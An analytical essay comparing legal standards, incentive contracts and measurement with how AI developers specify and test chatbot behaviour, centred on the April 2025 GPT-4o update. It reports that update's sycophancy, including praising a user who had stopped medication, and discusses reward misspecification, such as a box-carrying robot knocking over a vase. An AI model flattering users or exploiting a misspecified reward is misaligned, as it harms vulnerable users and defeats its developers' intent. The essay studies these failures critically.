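People can comply with a rule, as they can score well on a measure, while defeating its purpose. If a law's duties begin at 50 employees, a firm may stop hiring at 49. A judge who applies a standard instead of a rule can ask what the firm was trying to do.

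### How decided cases give a standard its content

"Reasonable care" means little by itself, but courts in countries such as England and the United States follow earlier decisions, which gradually make its meaning more specific. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground and injured a woman in the road. Balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), a chip of metal blinded a mechanic who had only one good eye. His employer knew about the eye, and the Lords held that it should have given him goggles, although employers did not usually provide them for such work. After these two decisions, a lawyer could advise a client that reasonable care depends on how likely an injury is and how bad it would be for the person at risk.

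The American judge Learned Hand put the same idea into a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. A $100 guard rail that would prevent a 1% chance of a $50,000 injury is required, because the expected loss of $500 exceeds the cost of the rail. The formula organises the argument, but courts seldom have figures for P, and someone still has to put a monetary value on an injury such as a lost eye.

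Judges sometimes try to turn a standard into a rule. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is coming must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, the Court heard a case in which getting out would have been useless and possibly dangerous, since a train could arrive while the driver walked back to his truck. The Court returned to asking what a reasonable driver would do.

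Good faith, which American law requires of both parties to a contract, is harder to define than care. In 1968 the legal scholar Robert Summers proposed that it has no general meaning and serves to exclude various kinds of bad faith, such as evading the spirit of a deal or deliberately doing a job badly. This approach is useful for contested qualities because people who disagree about what makes a reply warm may still agree that flattery, false cheer and lecturing are not warmth. A developer could begin with a list of failures and add new ones as they turn up.

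### Paying for work that nobody can count

Employers have to decide how much to leave to judgement when they set pay. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) describe firms that "got what they paid for". Sears paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose each year, and the managers produced steady growth by changing shipment dates and paying for services in advance.

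The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A larger bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the others, so the employer may do best to offer a smaller bonus or none. Their example is a teacher, who may do better work on a fixed salary than on pay linked to test scores, because the bonus would encourage the teacher to spend time on test practice at the expense of things like creative problem-solving.

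The argument for a fixed salary assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. Similarly, a language model enters each stage of training with habits from earlier stages, and it may keep them if no reward discourages them. Leaving warmth out of the reward is therefore most defensible when the starting model is already acceptably warm and the remaining rewards do not make it colder.

Baker and colleagues calculate how strong a bonus should be when the measure is imperfect. The worker knows how much effort will move the measure on a given day, compared with how much it will help the firm. Call this ratio μ, and suppose that it averages 1. At Sears, μ was high when a mechanic had a gullible customer, because a little effort would add a lot to measured profit and nothing to the firm's long-run value. In their model, the best bonus, as a share of what a success is worth to the firm, is:

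best bonus = 1 / (1 + variance of μ)

If μ is always 1, the firm should pay the full value as a bonus. If μ is 0.5 on half the days and 1.5 on the others, its variance is 0.25 and the best bonus is 80% of the value. With a variance of 1, the best bonus is 50%. The firm should therefore attach only a weak incentive to a badly distorted measure, even if the measure is right on average.

### When an employer will keep its word

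Many firms pay a bonus based on a manager's opinion. At Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, a bonus for qualities such as cooperation and dependability made up about half of a worker's pay in a typical year. Much of the rest depended on how many pieces the worker produced. Investment banks also base traders' pay partly on judgement, although they can measure a trader's results every day.

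No court can enforce such a bonus, because a judge cannot verify how cooperative somebody was. At the end of the year, the firm could save money by claiming that the worker had done badly. In Baker and colleagues' model, it will pay only if:

bonus ≤ yearly profit from being believed / discount rate

The profit from being believed is what the firm earns while staff trust its promises, minus what it would earn if they stopped. Suppose this is $1,000 a year and the firm discounts future profits at 10% a year. Its reputation is then worth $10,000, so it will pay a promised $5,000 bonus. If the firm is in trouble and discounts future profits at 25%, its reputation is worth only $4,000, and it will break the promise.

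Better measures can undermine such promises. Suppose a new sales metric lets the firm do nearly as well without its employees' trust, and the profit from being believed falls to $400 a year. At 10%, its reputation is again worth $4,000, so nobody should believe the promise of $5,000. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) prove, in their article of the same title, that good enough formal contracts can make every informal one impossible, including some that would otherwise have worked perfectly. But if a firm that broke its word would have no attractive formal contract to fall back on, a better metric makes the relationship more valuable and the promise safer.

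The model assumes that the worker can see how well they did, and so can tell when the firm cheats. But when a company promises the public that it will act on its testers' judgement, nobody outside the company knows what the testers concluded. Breaking the promise will hurt its reputation only if the product visibly fails or someone reveals the testers' conclusions.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

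Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not cover everything that might happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that AI objectives are incomplete for similar reasons. A buyer who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday probably doesn't mean to pay for rotten ones. People cannot think of every possibility, and writing down the ones they foresee takes time. A court could not verify some of these, and developers similarly do not know how to build some goals into a reward. The parties may also leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or to have a judge fill it when more is known.

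The paper's main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward covers only boxes. A human worker with the same contract would walk round the vase. She knows that courts and custom add implied terms to the contract, and that she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are normal and largely unavoidable, and that researchers should build systems that can consult outside norms, as the worker does. They also draw on Holmström and Milgrom to suggest that designers may need to reward a self-driving car less strongly for speed so that a much less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers can have its full effect.

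Another suggestion comes from economists' advice to sell a firm to the person whose decisions matter most. The developers of a photo-tagging system might base its reward partly on the company's wider results, including bad publicity, as well as on correct tags. This would penalise an offensive label that makes the news, but would miss any harm that doesn't affect those results, such as a user who gradually stops seeing friends.

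The vase is an easy case because hardly anyone would defend breaking it. Language models can now often predict what people would object to in such a situation, though predicting an objection is different from acting on it. Prediction is also not enough when a quality is contested. If half of a chatbot's users think a blunt reply is respectful and half think it cruel, there is no single implied term to find. Judges face such disagreements too, but they have the legal authority to end a dispute. A model that fills the gap has that authority only if the developer or the user grants it.

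### What judgement costs

Standards that rely on human judgement can give similar people very different results. American law lets judges grant asylum to people with a well-founded fear of persecution. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between applicants are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Workplace ratings have the same problem. Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff reported in 2000 that more than half of the variation in ratings of several thousand managers came from the habits of the individual raters.

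Judgement also leaves room for favouritism. On a British fruit farm that Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul studied, managers on fixed wages favoured workers they had social ties with, whatever the workers' ability. When their pay depended on output, the managers favoured the most able workers instead. Tying pay to output corrected the bias in that case, probably because the weight of picked fruit is close to what the farm wanted.

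People who judge by feel may exclude those unlike them. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite American banks, law firms and consultancies. More than half ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage, and they often looked for it in shared hobbies and backgrounds. An AI company's in-house testers could mistake their own taste in conversation for warmth. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) considers it a fair criticism that many people at leading AI companies use clever prompts or special versions of models, so their experience differs from the average user's.

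Finally, the people a decision affects may never learn the reasons for it. American juries often decide whether somebody took reasonable care, but they deliberate in secret and usually announce only who won. Their verdicts also set no precedent, so other people learn little from them about what counts as reasonable care. Similarly, when a tester says only that a model seems wrong, colleagues don't learn why.

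### Why institutions under suspicion turn to numbers

Given these drawbacks, outsiders may prefer even a poor number to an expert's judgement. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that experts usually adopt strict quantitative rules more because outsiders distrust their judgement than because the rules give better answers. Experts with secure authority rely on their own judgement and often resist attempts to replace it.

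His best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of its flood-control projects to exceed the costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies challenged the Corps's estimates, and the engineers responded with increasingly uniform methods for valuing things such as recreation. French state engineers, whose elite status was more secure, could rely more on their own judgement.

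Porter's account explains why a company may publish scores for warmth or sycophancy even if its own staff trust their impressions more. A score lets a suspicious reader check whether the company treated two models alike. The score may still be a bad measure, and Porter's history gives no reason to expect institutions to choose the best one available. The account describes a common pattern, but it rests on selected cases and does not establish how often distrust is the main reason institutions adopt scores.

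### The pain questions in American hospitals

An institution can also remove a number from its incentives. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, adjusts hospitals' payments partly according to a survey of patients. The survey used to ask how often staff controlled the patient's pain well and how often they did everything they could to help with it. During the opioid epidemic, doctors and politicians worried that hospitals were prescribing opioids to improve their scores. In November 2016 the agency that runs Medicare decided to drop these answers from the payment formula, starting with the 2018 financial year.

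The evidence that the questions had affected prescribing was weak. The agency wrote that it knew of no scientific study connecting the scores with opioid prescribing, and that it was acting out of caution. Doctors had reported feeling pressure to please patients, but those reports do not show how much they changed their prescriptions. Jay Lee and colleagues reported in 2017 that, among surgical patients in Michigan, hospitals that prescribed more opioids did not get better pain scores. Little money depended directly on the pain scores. Medicare tied about 2% of the relevant payments to performance, patients' experiences determined a quarter of that, and pain was one of eight topics.

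None of this rules out an effect on prescribing. Managers may have pressed doctors harder than the payments justified, and a comparison between hospitals would not reveal a doctor who prescribed more to please particular patients. The case for dropping the questions from the payment formula was that this would lose only a little information about pain if the worry was mistaken, whereas keeping them would encourage addiction if it was correct. Hospitals at first continued to ask patients about pain, with new questions from 2018 about how staff had discussed it. The agency removed those too in 2019, although it could have kept collecting the information without tying payments to it.

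### Standards for chatbots

AI developers now write documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI first released its Model Spec in 2024 and last updated it in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Anthropic published the current form of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Both companies use these documents in training, where judgements based on the text can become reward signals, but the documents themselves describe qualities such as honesty and warmth in prose.

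The Model Spec mixes rules with standards. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) assigns each instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override instructions at the highest level, which are mostly prohibitions. The lowest level consists of guidelines, which the model may set aside if the context implies it should, as when a request to talk like a pirate implies that swearing is acceptable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style belong at this level, whereas a user must ask explicitly before the model departs from truthfulness or objectivity. A user can therefore make the chatbot colder just by writing curtly, but shouldn't be able to make it less truthful that way.

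OpenAI uses examples to show how a principle applies, usually with one reply that complies and one that does not. In one, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku about a late-night McDonald's meal in a hotel room. The acceptable reply praises its detail, suggests an improvement and mentions that it lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllables. The other reply is just as friendly but doesn't mention the syllables, and OpenAI counts that omission as a violation. The example helps define "sycophantic", much as court cases help define "reasonable care". It doesn't fully settle the term's meaning, because the acceptable reply calls the poem "unique and evocative", which some readers would consider flattery.

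OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution and its case law. Its examples do accumulate as rulings do, but OpenAI writes both the principles and the cases, and no opposing party argues for a different result. Users can complain, and OpenAI has changed the text in response to public comments, but users cannot appeal to anyone independent of the company.

Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgement. It contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, but for most matters Anthropic explains its reasons and says it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. On emotional reliance, for example, the test is whether the person would approve of relying on Claude in this way if they thought about it, and Anthropic wants Claude to care whether the person has other sources of support. This standard can distinguish a grieving widow from a teenager who is avoiding his friends,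 which a daily time limit could not. But Claude has to guess what the person would think, usually from a few messages.

The two documents also differ slightly on whether kindness can justify a white lie. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid even the white lies that many people consider polite, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift. OpenAI tells its models to be polite but to avoid white lies that could amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interest. Read literally, that might permit a harmless white lie. Reasonable people disagree about this, and a written standard at least lets them see each company's position.

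OpenAI similarly argues that greater intelligence may replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there is a correct answer, but cannot settle which trade-offs between values to make. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to argue about.

### Turning the standard back into a score

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of how well a company's models meet its published standard, the Model Spec. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what would comply, and rates the reply from 1 to 7. It rates each reply five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. To check the notes, people labelled invented replies as compliant or not, and the researchers investigated every case where the grader disagreed with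 the label.

GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously. The prompts are simple, everyday requests, the score gives no extra weight to important ones, and the older models were trained before some of the current policies existed. The two-point difference between the newest models is well within random error for 596 prompts. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own responses, which might have raised its score.

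The test has fewer than three prompts for each point, so it can reveal a broad failure but not a gradual drift in tone. If staff start choosing models by this score, it will become a target like any other, so describing a quality in prose only postpones the problems of measurement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users shows what can happen when scores and judgement disagree. When OpenAI began work on the update, its Model Spec already had a suitable rule against sycophancy, and the company had people who knew that rule well.

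OpenAI explained on 2 May 2025 that it usually tests many small changes to a model separately and then combines them. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, more recent data and remembered information about users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, including the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before launching a model, OpenAI ran automated tests of its ability and personality, checked its safety, and gave it to a small share of users to compare their reactions with reactions to the old version. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks", looking for replies that seemed helpful, respectful and consistent with the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks involve taste.

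OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, though none tracked sycophancy, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the test results and user feedback against an impression that nobody had explained, and it decided to launch.

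The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), one user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

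OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had noticed something its measures missed. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers. Lambert is more sympathetic. He points out that researchers make their careers by raising scores, and that nearly every score looked good. He adds that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to describe, so testers can persuade themselves either that something is wrong or that nothing is.

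### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and user trials look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

OpenAI has since tested models for emotional reliance before release. In October 2025 it added a section to the Model Spec, at the highest level of authority, discouraging replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. When it updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI wrote that problems of tone and conversational flow do not always show up in benchmarks and that it had responded to user feedback.

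It is harder to tell whether testers' judgement now carries more weight. OpenAI's release notes from May 2025 to August 2026 record no launch that testers stopped, but they would be unlikely to list a model that was never released. They do show that OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it. In that case, automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags.

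Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its corrections and had not had them independently verified. It asked who had approved the April update, what the release thresholds were, and how the update had scored, and it pointed to public tests for sycophancy. These questions are reasonable, and they fit Porter's account because distrust of the company's judgement led its critics to ask for numbers.

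### How often are the testers right?

The GPT-4o case is a single launch, and people heard about the testers' doubts because the launch went wrong. If testers express vague doubts about a third of all updates, they will have doubted a third of the bad ones by luck alone. Suppose instead that OpenAI had kept a record of 40 launches, with these invented results:

| | Launch went badly | Launch went well |
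|---|---|---|
| Testers had raised a concern | 4 | 8 |
| Testers had raised no concern | 1 | 27 |

These testers would have caught four of the five bad launches, but two-thirds of their concerns would have been false alarms. Blocking every launch they doubted would be worthwhile only if a bad launch did more than twice as much harm as needlessly holding back a good one. A model that encourages people to stop taking their medication surely meets that condition, but one with a slightly irritating tone may not. The testers' value depends on all four cells of the table, and OpenAI has described only one launch, which belongs in the top left-hand cell.

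For such a record to be useful, each tester would have to write down a verdict before seeing any scores, and say what the fault was and who it might harm. Otherwise "slightly off" could count as a correct prediction of almost any failure. The company would also have to decide in advance what counts as going badly, for example a rise in users' dependence after three months. It would need to follow up on launches that testers block, for example with a trial on informed volunteers, because if nobody uses the model, nobody can find out whether the testers were wrong.

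Forty launches would take years, as OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Blind trials would be faster. The company could train versions that are slightly too flattering, pair each with a normal version and ask testers which is which. A tester who guessed would get 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2% of the time. But these trials would test whether testers can detect a fault that the company already knows about, which is easier than noticing a new one.

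Studies from other fields give little support for relying on expert judgement. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula or statistical rule. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the clinicians were clearly better in only a few studies. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test. The more often managers overruled the test, the worse their hires were, as measured by how long they stayed.

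Those comparisons were possible because the researchers had an outcome to check, such as a diagnosis or the length of a job. The GPT-4o testers, however, were useful because they noticed something that nobody had thought to measure. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began the research on clinicians and formulas, described such an exception in 1954. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday as usual, but somebody who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. The hiring results suggest that people too often think they have found such an exception.

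A company without a record of its testers' judgements could therefore treat a concern as a reason to delay and investigate rather than as a veto. In April 2025 OpenAI could have held the update for a week, asked the testers for the replies that bothered them, and checked whether the new model agreed with users more than the old one did.
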